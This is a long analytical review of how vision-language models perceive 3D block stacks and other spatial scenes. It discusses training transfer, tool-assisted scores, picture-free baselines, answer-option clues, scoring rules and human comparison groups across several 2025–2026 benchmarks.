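Ryu and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, each on only one of the three puzzle types, and gave them the full block test. They scored 48.0%, 51.5% and 40.8%. If the test contains equal numbers of each type, a model that got 90% on its own type and stayed at 30% on the other two would score 50%. So unless these models learned even their own type poorly, training on one type hardly helped with the others, although all three use the same sort of stack.

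The models seem to have learned how to answer a particular kind of question rather than how to reconstruct stacks. A model that had learned to reconstruct them should have done better, because the height of every column is most of what it needs for any of the three types.

Another experiment supports this. The researchers built a second training set of the same size. It also showed block scenes, but its questions were about the relative direction and distance of objects, as in many tests that use photographs. Training on it raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on direction questions about real scenes from 31.4% to 43.4%. Training on the original block puzzles left that score unchanged and lowered accuracy on distance questions from 74.1% to 67.4%. The training carried over from drawings to photographs only when the type of question stayed the same.

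This second training set also helps to rule out the possibility that the MindCube gains came only from practice with answer options. Such practice may explain part of the block-test improvement for three of the four models in the table, which had scored below the 25% expected from guessing. But if it were enough to raise a MindCube score, training on the direction and distance questions should have raised it too, and instead the score fell from 39.1% to 32.8%.

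When the training puzzles had no colour clues, the directly trained 3B model's score fell from 94.8% to 61.7% on the block test and from 49.1% to 41.2% on MindCube. Ryu and colleagues think that coloured blocks teach a model to use landmarks, which would also help in real scenes. The block score may be lower simply because the test contains coloured puzzles and this model had not been trained on any.

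Other kinds of spatial training did not help with blocks. Four models were trained further from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, each on at least 25,000 other spatial examples. They scored between 25.5% and 30.6% on the block test, compared with 29.9% for the original. If a lack of data causes the failures, the missing data must be quite specific.

The most surprising gain was in counting objects in real scenes, where Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score rose from 35.1% to 72.1% after direct training, even though none of the training puzzles asks for a number. Ryu and colleagues suggest that the model got better at telling objects apart. But the version that reasons in writing reached only 43.3% after training on the same puzzles, so the direct version's gain may come partly from a change in which numbers it tends to give. Asking the same questions without the pictures would show how much of the gain depends on seeing the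 objects.

### Reinforcement learning on games

Tong and colleagues trained four models on much broader material, using 5,000 questions from 20 of the games in GameQA. The models had seven or eight billion parameters. The training used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, and it kept the vision encoder and the connector frozen.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 22.6% to 26.8% on the 3D games used in training, and from 23.6% to 27.1% on 3D games left out of training. It also gained an average of 2.33 points on seven general tests, which mostly cover mathematics, charts and academic subjects. Two of the other three models also improved on the 3D games left out of training, by 4.2 and 6.2 points, which makes it less likely that Qwen's 3.5-point gain there was luck. The fourth model lost 0.4 points.

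These gains are small compared with the gap between models and people, who scored 79.2% on the unseen 3D games. But they came from only 5,000 examples spread over many kinds of puzzle, about 250 per game.

Tong and colleagues also trained the same models by ordinary fine-tuning, on 40,000 examples with written solutions. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were quite different:

| Training | 3D games used in training | Unseen 3D games | Seven general tests |
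|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 23.6% | 49.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, 5,000 examples | 26.8% | 27.1% | 52.3% |
| Fine-tuning, 40,000 examples | 42.1% | 26.8% | 47.3% |

Fine-tuning produced a far larger gain on familiar games and lowered the general scores. Tong and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalises better, but this model did about equally well on the unseen 3D games with either method. Reinforcement learning appears to generalise better to those games mainly because its gain on the familiar ones was so small. The two methods also used different amounts of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

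Practice with 3D games seems to have helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B on unseen 3D games barely more than practice with other visual problems did. When the researchers applied the same reinforcement learning to 8,000 problems about geometry and mathematical functions, with no games, the model's score on the unseen 3D games rose to 26.8%, compared with 27.0% in the matching run with game questions. Reinforcement learning may have improved general habits, such as working through a problem carefully, instead of teaching the model about space.

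Training on more games helped a little. With about 5,000 examples in total, a smaller model gained 1.2 points on unseen games after training on 4 games, 1.0 after 10 and 1.8 after 20. Going through 500 examples ten times raised the score on unseen games by 2.5 points, more than going through 5,000 examples once. If the problem were simply a shortage of examples, the larger set should have helped more, although differences this small may not be reliable.

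### How to interpret a large gain with little transfer

When training improves a model's performance a lot on one task and little on others, the model may have learned a trick that works only on the training program's pictures, or a real skill with limited uses. It may also have learned a general skill but improved little on the other tests because they are hard for unrelated reasons.

*PURESPACE* shows how hard it can be to choose between these. Li and colleagues trained a separate small network for each of its three tasks: rotation, top views and completion. The completion network scored 99.8% on the easier version of its own task, but only 26.1% on rotation and 25.9% on top views, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The top-view network scored 23.8% on rotation. Of the six possible combinations of training task and different test task, only training on top views and testing on completion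 showed clear transfer.

The networks in Li and colleagues' study are not given the question. They convert each picture into a list of numbers and choose the option whose list is closest to that of the original solid. A network trained to match a solid to a rotated view of it will still choose the option most like the original when the task is to find the missing piece. It would fail even with a perfect grasp of the shape, so its failure does not establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that the networks learned patterns specific to each task and no general idea of space.

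A fairer test would freeze such a network and train a small probe on its output for the new task. If the network had learned something general about shape, the probe should need fewer examples than one trained on an untrained network's output.

Low transfer is stronger evidence in VLMs because they receive the question. A narrow trick should fail when the stacks come from a different program, stand on a larger grid, or have overhanging blocks, while a real skill should still work after at least some of these changes. A real skill should also make related tasks faster to learn. For instance, a model trained on turning puzzles should need fewer examples to master flat views than a model without that training.

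A tester can check whether a transfer test measures something other than reading 3D layouts by adding a correct description of the layout to each question. If the model's score stays the same, misreading the layout was not what limited it, and training on block stacks could not have helped. This may be true of MMSI-Bench for small models, whose scores before training were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

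The results of Ryu and colleagues are best explained by real skills tied to particular types of question. Their models coped with new camera angles, and training on direction questions carried over from block drawings to photographs. A trick that depended on one program's pictures could not have done this. But training on one type of puzzle barely helped with another. *SpatiaLab* describes a similar limit for answer formats. Its fine-tuning helped a lot on structured tasks but did little for open-ended answers, and sometimes made them worse.

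Correct written reasoning was not essential for a high score on the block test. Ryu and colleagues first trained one version of the 3B model on written solutions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, keeping those with a correct final answer. The solutions often described the stacks wrongly, but after reinforcement learning this version still scored 96.5% on the block test, the highest of all the versions that reason in writing. On MindCube it scored 43.0%, slightly below the 45.3% of the version trained without these solutions.

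### What larger models do better

If models fail because they lack a particular kind of training material, making them larger should help mainly with tasks that their existing material already teaches. The table gives scores on the October 2026 set of block tasks for Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning or tools. It also gives the score for always choosing the most common answer.

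| Task | 0.8 billion | 27 billion | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is any column above a given height? | 47.6% | 89.6% | 77.0% |
| Does the object fit in the container? | 40.0% | 79.2% | 50.0% |
| How many different colours are there? | 6.0% | 45.2% | 24.0% |
| How many floors are visible? | 45.6% | 71.8% | 43.0% |
| Which flat view does not belong? | 37.3% | 55.7% | 37.3% |
| Which colours are most common? | 0.0% | 18.0% | 9.0% |
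| How many blocks are there? | 33.4% | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| How many blocks of each colour? | 0.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

The first six tasks improved by 18 to 42 points. Counting all the blocks improved by 6.4 points and counting them by colour improved by 3.0. The five tasks not shown each changed by at most 6.2 points. Size evidently helps with judgments about an object as a whole, but much less with an exact account of its blocks.

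Some of the large gains are less impressive than they look. The smallest model was right about column height less than half the time, far below the score for always giving the same answer, so much of its 42-point disadvantage came from poor guessing. Google's Gemma 4 models show the same effect on the total count, where the score rose from 8.2% for the smallest model to 35.0% for the 31-billion-parameter one, barely above the score for always giving the most common total.

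Larger vision encoders don't fully explain the gains. The 9- and 27-billion-parameter Qwen models have encoders of nearly the same size, but accuracy at finding the wrong flat view rose from 45.7% in the smaller model to 55.7% in the larger. *MosaicThinker* (2026) suggests that larger models have an advantage in real scenes because they have learned more facts, such as the usual size of a chair, and can judge other objects by comparison, but plain cubes don't provide such a reference.

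Comparing models of different sizes doesn't isolate the effect of training data, because developers may also train larger models on different material. Still, going from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters raised the score for exact counts of the blocks of each colour by only three points, while fine-tuning the larger model on 800 examples of that task raised it by more than 65.

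## Seeing unaided and seeing with tools

Giving a model software tools can raise its score without changing the model itself, and takes fewer resources than training. With these tools, the model can crop and enlarge a picture, draw on it, or run code that measures it.

An unaided VLM gets one set of visual tokens. It can reason at length and shift its attention among them, but the vision encoder processes the picture only once. A VLM with tools writes a command, a program runs it, and the model receives the result. If the result is a crop or an enlarged region, it goes through the encoder and gives the model new visual tokens. If it is a measurement, such as the colour of a pixel or the number of separate red areas, it arrives as text and doesn't go through the encoder.

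A model with tools can extract more information about a stack than its visual features contain, because the code it runs works on the original pixels.

### How code could read a block drawing

A stack of nine blocks stands on a floor known to be two squares by three, with heights of 2 2, 2 1 and 1 1 in the rows from back to front. A program could recover this height map from an isometric drawing that shows every visible block edge as a line.

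1. **Find the edges.** The program looks for sharp changes in brightness and joins them into straight lines. In an isometric drawing, these lines run in only three directions: vertical, and 30 degrees either side of horizontal.
2. **Fit the grid.** Neighbouring vertical grid lines are a distance d apart, so each cube edge is d / cos 30° long on the page. A spacing of 55 pixels gives an edge of 64. Extending the lines in all three directions divides the page into equal triangles, two for each fully visible face.
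3. **Label the faces.** Each of these triangles has block edges on two sides. The third side has no line, because it cuts across the middle of a face. If the missing line is vertical, the triangle belongs to a top face. Otherwise it belongs to one of the two side faces.
4. **Fill in the height map.** For a column whose top block is at vertical position v on the page, rearranging the formula for that position gives a height of h = v + (x + y)/2, measured in cube edges.

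In the last step, the program matches each top face to a column. Columns with the same value of x − y stand diagonally behind one another, so their tops line up vertically on the page. If all the tops are visible, the lowest belongs to the front column, the next one up belongs to the column behind it, and so on. For example, the columns at (2, 2) and (1, 1) have their top blocks at −1 and 1, so their heights are −1 + 2 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2. Repeating this for the other four columns completes the map, and the heights add up to nine.

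The program can then check its answer by drawing the stack and comparing the result with the original. It could even try every possible height map. With heights from zero to three, six columns allow 4,096 maps, and only one matches this drawing. For the tower of three on a two-by-two floor, three of the 256 maps match, so the search would also show that the total is ambiguous.

Code doesn't remove the need for sight completely:

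| Step | What the model may still have to see or decide |
|---|---|
| Find the edges | Where the stack is, and which lines are shadows or printed patterns |
| Fit the grid | Whether the view is isometric, how large the floor is, and which floor square the lowest corner belongs to |
| Label the faces | Whether the drawing shows every edge |
| Fill in the height map | What the question assumes about hidden blocks |
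| Check the result | Whether a mismatch comes from a wrong height or from noise in the picture |

If all the pictures come from one generator, a programmer can settle these points in advance, and the code then needs no VLM. For a photograph of wooden blocks on a patterned rug, nearly all of these points depend on the VLM.

### BabyVision scores with and without code

In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score of any model on BabyVision, Chen and colleagues' test of early visual skills, with 49.7% compared with 94.1% for adults. Leaderboards now list Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 95.4%, but it was able to run Python code, unlike Gemini 3 Pro.

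Few models have scores both with and without tools. Alibaba's Qwen team reports both for two of its models in the Qwen3.8-27B model card. For the earlier Kimi K3, NVIDIA lists 85.7% under "BabyVision with Python". Its unaided score comes from a separate test in *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Date of score | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | 49.7% | – |
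| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2026 | 12.6% | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | August 2026 | 28.9% | – |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | August 2026 | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 55.1% | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | – | 95.4% |

Unaided scores have risen a lot. Qwen3.8-27B scored 37 points higher without code than Qwen3.6-27B, which has the same number of parameters, so the improvement didn't require a larger model.

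Models also differ in their skill with tools. Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-27B were one point apart without code, but code added 20 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 6 for Qwen3.7-Plus. A ranking based on scores with code therefore partly reflects how well models program and check their results. These skills can improve with further training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more computation used in the later stages of training.

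Two other scores are harder to interpret because it is unclear whether the models had tools. LLM Stats, a website that collects test results, listed Kimi K2.6 at 68.5% in June 2026, and leaderboards list Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba launched in August 2026, at 82.0%. Knowing whether tools were used could change the interpretation, since 82.0% is far above Qwen3.8-27B's unaided score but below its score with code.

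None of the scores after January is for block counting alone. Only about 22 of BabyVision's 388 questions ask for a block count, so a model could get all of them wrong and still score 94%. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro's 95.4% guarantees only about four correct block counts. The model probably got many more right, but we can't tell from the overall score.

### How much comes from enlarging the picture

Kimi K3 scored 31 points higher with Python than without tools, but different testers measured the two scores, so the gap may partly reflect differences in testing. *ResVision* compares several kinds of help under the same conditions, with maximum reasoning effort and three runs for each score.

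| Condition | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture, no tools | 55.1% | 47.2% |
| Resized picture, no tools | 74.1% | 70.9% |
| Original picture, with cropping and zooming | 59.4% | 56.6% |
| Resized picture, with crops shown beside the full picture | 80.8% | 77.8% |

Resizing the picture in advance helped far more than letting the model choose what to enlarge. In the second row, the model still answers from one pass over the picture and runs no code. "Unaided" scores evidently depend on picture size, and much of the gain from Python may come from enlarging the picture.

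A program picks the new size by measuring how fine the detail is. It calculates

s = p × f / τ

where s is the factor by which to enlarge the width and height, p is the width of a visual token in pixels, f is the number of times a fine pattern repeats per pixel, and τ is the most repeats allowed per token. If tokens are 32 pixels wide, a pattern repeats every 16 pixels and the limit is one repeat per token, then s = 32 × (1/16) / 1 = 2. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of tokens, so the program also has upper and lower limits.

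Enlarging a picture can help even though it adds no information, because the encoder blurs details that share a token and the language model has trouble using crowded tokens. To test the second effect, *ResVision* used strips with 6 to 20 objects spread across ten tokens. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next counted at least 93% of the strips correctly with fewer than ten objects, 26.7% with ten, and none with more. A linear probe on the same tokens gave the right count for every test strip.

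This can't be the main problem in a large, clear block drawing, where a cube with 64-pixel edges is about three and a half tokens wide. But enlarging a drawing a quarter as wide could help considerably.

Using more tokens per picture can lower scores. Kimi K3 with cropping tools averaged 78.7% across BabyVision and four other tests when every picture had a target of 2,048 tokens, but 73.6% when the target was 5,120. The method also does not always improve counting. On CountQA, a separate set of counting questions, the full version raised the scores of three of the four models tested but lowered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's from 77.3% to 73.5%.

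Cropping can make it harder for a model to relate a detail to the complete scene. In a test with 50 BabyVision pictures, the model did this correctly 72% of the time when it saw the full picture beside the enlarged crop, but only 40% to 58% of the time with the crop alone. Block stacks could make this worse, because one group of identical cubes looks much like another. A model that crops a stack into pieces might count the cubes near a border twice.

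On BabyVision's 91 spatial questions, which include block counting, the average score of four models rose from 39.7% unaided to 68.1% with resizing and cropping. People scored 94.7%, so better access to detail closed about half of the gap between the models and people.

### Where code fails on realistic pictures

Results from *ActiveVision* (July 2026) are much less favourable to models. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) introduce this test in *An Exam for Active Observers*. Its 17 tasks require repeated looking, such as counting separate regions, following a rope through a tangle, or finding shapes that match a template. None of them shows a block stack, but several require the same careful enumeration as counting blocks.

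A program first draws each scene exactly, so the correct answer is known. An image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic picture, for example by making a tangle of curves look like ropes on driftwood. The generator could have changed some answers, but three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 questions, so it can't have changed many.

| Model | Unaided | Writing and running code |
|---|---|---|
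| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |

More reasoning hardly helped the unaided models. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased its cost per question almost a hundredfold and its score from 2.4% to 10.6%. The models also tended to count too few items, especially in crowded pictures. Models overcounted in the October 2026 block tasks, so VLMs do not always miscount in the same direction.

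Code helped most with comparing shapes, because a program can cut out a template and measure how well it fits elsewhere. It helped least with following paths. With code, GPT-5.5 solved only one of 25 path-following questions, and Claude Fable 5 solved ten. No model with code solved any of the five questions about counting tangled loops.

One failure shows how a correct method can give a wrong answer. The task was to count the enclosed areas in a network of lines, in a picture with a cobblestone texture. For a connected network that lies flat, the number of enclosed areas is

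edges − corners + 1

The true network had 77 edges and 68 corners, which gives 10 areas. GPT-5.5's code did not fully separate the network from the texture and found 67 edges and 56 corners, so the formula gave 12. In a maze, Claude's code classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and drew a route through it. Claude looked at the drawn route and accepted it.

The second mistake is more worrying. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model with weak vision can't detect when its code is wrong. Their examples support this, though they don't report how often models missed a visible error. Running the same agents on the clean original drawings would show how much of the failure comes from realistic textures and how much from the tasks themselves.

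These scores don't contradict the high BabyVision scores, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8, and the models they did test are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Still, a model that does well on puzzle drawings by using code may not do well on photographs.

### Answering by drawing

Drawing a dot on each block can help people count because it shows which blocks they have already counted. A VLM could do the same by running code that adds dots at chosen coordinates and then looking at the marked picture, but it would still have to place each dot on the right block.

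BabyVision-Gen, the drawing version of BabyVision, tests image generators. Nano Banana Pro scored 18.3% overall but only 13.0% on the 59 spatial questions among the 280. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 9.8% overall, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit scored 4.8%.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the drawings by comparing them with solutions that people had marked. Its grades for Nano Banana Pro agreed with human grades in 96.1% of cases, so grading errors can't explain the low scores. Nano Banana Pro's best score was 35.4%, for circling differences between pictures, and it scored 21.1% on choosing another view of a 3D structure.

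Chen and colleagues caution against comparing these scores directly with those for text answers. A generator has to solve the problem and draw the solution accurately without spoiling the picture, so a low score doesn't show which part failed.

Code can separate seeing from drawing, because a program draws exactly what its instructions specify. *Solve Vision with Code* (2026) compares agents that write code to produce a video answer with models that generate the video directly. Across 500 visual reasoning tasks, the coding agents did better. This suggests that exact drawing is easier through code, but it doesn't establish that the agents see better.

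### Whether a score reached with code shows perception

One could argue that a vision-language model using tools does see the scene. Together, the model and its tools take in a picture and report correct facts about it, and people also use magnifying glasses and rulers. The model still has to recognise what kind of picture it has, choose a suitable method and judge the result.

The weakness in this argument is that the same score with code could reflect very different amounts of perception. To handle a clean isometric drawing, the model may only need to recognise the type of drawing, since Roberts's software could already locate simple solids in 1963. But if the image has a cobblestone texture, the model has to notice that the code has failed to distinguish the stones from the lines.

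The type of tool also matters. A model that enlarges part of a stack still counts the cubes from visual features, while one that samples pixel colours and calculates the height map receives the structure as text. Testers could separate the two by allowing only tools that return pictures in one run and only tools that return text in another. They could also insert a wrong measurement into a tool's output, such as a column one block too high, and record how often the model detects the conflict with the picture.

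Unaided scores are the relevant ones for explaining why VLMs misread blocks. A correct answer obtained with code doesn't show whether the encoder kept the height of a column or whether the language model can use it.

For practical work, the score with tools is often more useful. Someone who wants to count the parts in a large set of clean technical drawings has little reason to stop the model from using code. Code also leaves a record that a person can inspect, such as a picture of the edges it found. But the test pictures should resemble the ones in the job in their shadows, textures and camera angles.

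Tools can be too slow or too expensive to use. On *ActiveVision*, the agents took 12 to 15 minutes per question and cost between $2.74 and $7.63, while people needed about 34 seconds. A robot that has to pick up a block before the pile shifts can't wait that long. However, a short fixed program for one kind of scene could be much faster than an agent that writes new code each time.

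## How to read a score on these tests

A score is only a count of right answers, whether or not the model used tools. Concluding from it that a model can or cannot see 3D structure requires assuming that the answers depend on the picture and that the scoring rule is neither too harsh nor too generous. It also requires assuming that the people in the comparison did the same task under similar conditions, and that results on this kind of puzzle generalize to other kinds of tasks. Each of these assumptions fails for at least one published result.

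### Scores without the picture

A simple check is to ask the same questions without the pictures. Three models answered the October 2026 set of 13 block tasks both ways, without written reasoning. The table gives each model's score with pictures first, then its score without them.

| Question | Always the most common answer | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma4-31B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object's outline symmetrical? | 58% | 57.0% → 57.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% | 58.0% → 58.0% |
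| Are the blocks of one colour connected? | 51% | 55.2% → 51.0% | 61.4% → 51.0% | 53.0% → 51.0% |
| How many floors are visible? | 43% | 71.8% → 43.0% | 61.0% → 43.0% | 61.2% → 43.0% |
| Is any column above a given height? | 77% | 89.6% → 77.0% | 83.0% → 23.0% | 78.0% → 23.0% |
| How many blocks are there? | 34% | 39.8% → 0.0% | 35.0% → 0.0% | 22.2% → 34.0% |

Without pictures, all three models answered "3" to every question about floors, which is right for 43 of the 100 objects. They also repeated a single answer on the connection question and scored 51%. On symmetry, they did no better with pictures than without, so their scores of 56% to 58% are not evidence that they can judge symmetry.

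On column height, Qwen3.5-27B scored 77% and Gemma4-31B 23% without seeing a single column. Qwen always answered no and Gemma always answered yes.

A large drop in score when the picture is removed can be misleading too, because it doesn't prove that the model had been using the picture to count. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 39.8% to zero at counting blocks because it answered "0" without a picture, a sensible reply when there are no blocks to see. Its score with the picture was only 5.8 points above the 34% it would have got by always giving the most common total. GLM-4.6V-Flash always answered "10" without a picture, and scored higher that way than it did with one.

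It therefore helps to compare a score with two baselines. Random guessing among *k* options is right 1/*k* of the time on average. Always giving the most common answer is right in a share *b* of cases, where *b* is that answer's share of the answer key. A score *s* can then be corrected with

c = (s − b) / (1 − b)

If a model answers some questions from the picture and gives the most common answer to the rest, *c* is the share it answers from the picture. For Qwen3.5-27B's block count, *c* is (0.398 − 0.34) / 0.66, or about 9%. For GLM-4.6V-Flash's best score on column height, 90%, *c* is 57%. Using the 50% expected from random guessing as *b* would give a *c* of 80% instead.

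Nobody can deliberately favor the most common answer without seeing the answer key. People scored 63.3% on column height, well below the 77% that always answering "no" would earn, but they didn't know that the answer was usually "no", so their score may still reflect what they saw.

The choice of baseline also changes how close models seem to people. Averaged over all 13 tasks, people scored 70.0% and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 51.5%, which is 74% of the human score. But always giving the most common answer would average 36.7%, and the model's margin over that baseline is only 44% of the human margin.

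### Clues in the answer options

The testers also turned the block count into a multiple-choice question with a deliberate flaw. They listed five totals in increasing order and always put the correct total third. On the same pictures, twelve models scored 39 points higher on average than they did with open answers. Gemma4-31B scored 78% with the pictures. Without them, it picked the third option every time and scored 100%.

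Shuffling the options would remove only part of this clue. Two options were always below the right total and two were above it, so a model could still choose the middle value. A test maker has to vary both the position of the right answer and its rank among the numbers. The five-option counting task by Rim and colleagues apparently had no such clue, since every model scored about 20%, which is what guessing would produce.

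Open answers make guessing harder but don't prevent it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 522 open questions about photographs and video clips, such as whether a diver can see a particular fish. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. Without them, it still got 67 of the questions right at least once in three attempts, mostly ones with two possible answers. Elorian, the company that built the test with Scale AI, therefore makes too strong a claim in its announcement, *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), when it says "a model can't pass by guessing" because an answer must meet every point in a marking scheme.

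The 6.6% may also underestimate how well the model can score by guessing, because it was instructed not to guess in this run. A fairer control would attach the picture from a different question and leave the instructions unchanged. Still, the 47-point drop is far too large for guessing to explain most of the original score.

### Strict and lenient scoring

Suppose a model has to count the blocks of each of eight colours and gets each count right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all eight are right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If each count is right 99% of the time, the chance is 92%, and at 72% it is 7%.

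The last two results are close to the scores on the colour-counting task, where people got 93.3% and Gemma4-31B got 7.2%. The 86-point gap on complete answers could therefore come from a gap of about 27 points on single counts. Exact match can also make progress look sudden, because a model that improves from 72% to 90% on single counts goes from 7% to 43% on complete answers.

Mistakes are not independent. Without written reasoning, Gemma4-31B got 53.6% of the colours present in an object right. If its mistakes were independent, it would get every colour right in less than 1% of objects with eight colours, but the actual figure was 4.0% of all objects. Mistakes tend to cluster in difficult objects, leaving a few easy ones with none. The true gap between people and models on single counts is therefore probably wider than 27 points.

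The average size of the errors gives information that exact match leaves out:

average error = (|g₁ − t₁| + |g₂ − t₂| + … + |gₙ − tₙ|) / n

where *g* is the number the model gives and *t* is the true one. On the total number of blocks, where the best exact-match score was barely above that of a fixed guess, the lowest average error of an open model was 0.82 blocks, compared with 1.04 for always giving the median. On the number of different colours, the lowest error was 0.44, compared with 1.22 for the median. Models evidently do much better than a fixed guess at counting colours, but only a little better at counting blocks.

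Average error can also distinguish between two scores near zero. Without written reasoning, the twelve open models averaged 0.7% on counting blocks by colour and 0.2% on describing how two objects differ. Their answers were off by an average of 0.80 blocks per number on the first task and 3.70 on the second.

This measure also has weaknesses. The 0.80 covers all 12 colours, including those missing from an object, where zero is an easy right answer. For the colours present, the average error was 1.02 blocks, while the true count averaged only 1.48. When the testers accepted counts that were off by one, the share of answers marked fully correct rose from 0.7% to 20.9%. But being off by one is a serious mistake for a colour with only one or two blocks.

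Guo and colleagues also require an answer to earn every point in the marking scheme, but 71.5% of their questions have only one point, so this rule can't explain most of the low scores. Another language model, Claude Opus 5, marks each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, without seeing the picture. Graders from OpenAI and Google agreed with it on more than 95% of the answers they checked.

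Agreement between graders doesn't guarantee the reference answers are fair. One question is whether two more books would fit on a shelf between a light blue book and a separator. GPT-6 Astra answered that the gap is too small. The reference answer is yes, if someone first pushes the other books to the left and stands them more upright. The model may have judged the gap correctly and assumed the other books would stay where they were.

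### The people in the comparison

The human score on colour counting rests on only 30 answers, which is why its 95% interval is as wide as 79% to 98%. The testers used the Wilson interval. If *p* is the share of right answers, *n* is the number of answers and *z* is 1.96, it runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Even the lower end of the range for the human score is far above the best model's 7.2%, so we can safely conclude that people are better. If the gap were only ten points, 30 answers would not be enough to show it.

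The gap between people and models is unusually large on colour counting, however. People averaged only 18.5 points more than the best model over all 13 tasks. Three tasks (the colour counts, the most common colours and the total number of blocks) account for more than half of people's total lead over the best open models.

Other tests used quite different groups of people:

| Test | People | Questions | Human score |
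|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 set, colour counts | 30 volunteers aged 16 to 35 | One each | 93.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 20 paid annotators | 522 in all | 93.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 16 adults with degrees | 388 each | 94.1% |
| Ryu and colleagues | 31 people | 30 each | 95% |
| *ActiveVision* | 3 people | 85 | 96.1% |

The human scores are nearly the same, partly because test makers tend to keep questions that people find clear. Guo and colleagues started with 3,466 questions and kept 522, dropping any on which three rounds of reviewers did not all agree. This is a sensible way to remove ambiguity, but it also raises the human score. The gap between people and models could be smaller on unselected questions about the same photographs. The October 2026 testers used a program to remove ambiguous objects and did not select questions by human agreement. Their volunteers did little better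 than guessing on symmetry.

Human scores also depend on time and motivation. The volunteers came from the testers' own networks, were unpaid and spent an average of 95 seconds per question. The best model outscored them on the container question, but a person with a pencil and ten minutes might have matched it. The three people who took *ActiveVision* needed only about 34 seconds per question.

People and models don't always receive the same instructions either. The October 2026 testers left the required answer format out of people's instructions, but a model got no credit if a program couldn't read its answer. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that meaningful comparisons between people and AI need more rigorous and transparent human baselines, and they provide a checklist for reporting them.

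### Whether one test stands for a general ability

Two recent tests with photographs give opposite impressions of how close models are to people. In the first, from the company Andon Labs, a model draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 interior photographs. *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task and found that most models did no better than models that drew a typical floor plan without any photographs. *Blueprint-Bench 2*, which followed in May 2026, now lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 0.586, the same as the human score.

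The second is the test by Guo and colleagues, where people scored 93.1% and the best model in the original results, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Scale Labs has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, too close to GPT-6 Astra to say which is better. Gemini 4 Carbon is not among the models in these results, but several others appear on both lists:

| Model | Floor plans (human: 0.586) | Questions about photographs and videos (human: 93.1%) |
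|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 | 44.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.419 | 40.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.386 | 41.6% |

Models that do well on one test mostly do well on the other. The tests differ mainly in the gap they show between models and people. That gap depends on the scoring rules and the choice of questions as well as on the models. The similar rankings don't prove that both tests measure the same spatial skill, since newer models tend to be better at many things.

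On the physical and spatial questions alone in the test by Guo and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% and people scored 94.9%. The test also includes social questions, but these don't explain the gap.

Scores also vary within that category. In a single run on 27 questions about what someone or something can reach, such as how many white-haired people could touch a lamp post without moving, GPT-6 Astra got 6 right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 16. These numbers are rough because there were so few questions, but GPT-6 Astra was clearly not better at judging reach, despite its higher overall score.

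A model that solves a hard spatial problem may still fail an easy one, whereas a tester can often assume that a person who solves the hard one can also solve the easy one. Across the 13 block tasks, the rank correlation between people's scores and the best open-model scores was −0.01, where 1 would mean that both sets of scores put the tasks in the same order. With only 13 tasks, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7.

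Some evidence suggests that block tests reveal a wider weakness. Guo and colleagues asked whether the letter T on a shop front would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra answered yes because the two line up in the picture, although the sign is not directly under the letter. Mistaking overlap in the picture for alignment in space made up 14.6% of the failures on still pictures, and it hardly became less common when models had tools. The percentage is approximate because Claude Opus 5 sorted the failures from the written answers, without seeing the pictures.

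### The dispute over the word "blind"

In their 2024 study of simple shapes, *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues wrote that the models' vision is at worst "like an intelligent person that is blind making educated guesses". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the title and framing that July. He found the failures interesting but argued that a few failures on geometric tasks don't justify calling vision models blind, just as an inability to count letters doesn't make a language model useless.

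Willison's comparison is about usefulness, so it doesn't settle the disputed claim about sight. A model could be useful and still answer many questions about pictures without really using the pictures.

The best argument for calling these models "blind" is that some of their answers hardly depend on the picture. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a larger group of interlocking circles, it nearly always answered "five". Later models said that a five-legged puma had four legs. On outline symmetry, the three models in the October 2026 control scored the same with and without pictures, as you would expect of someone who could not see them.

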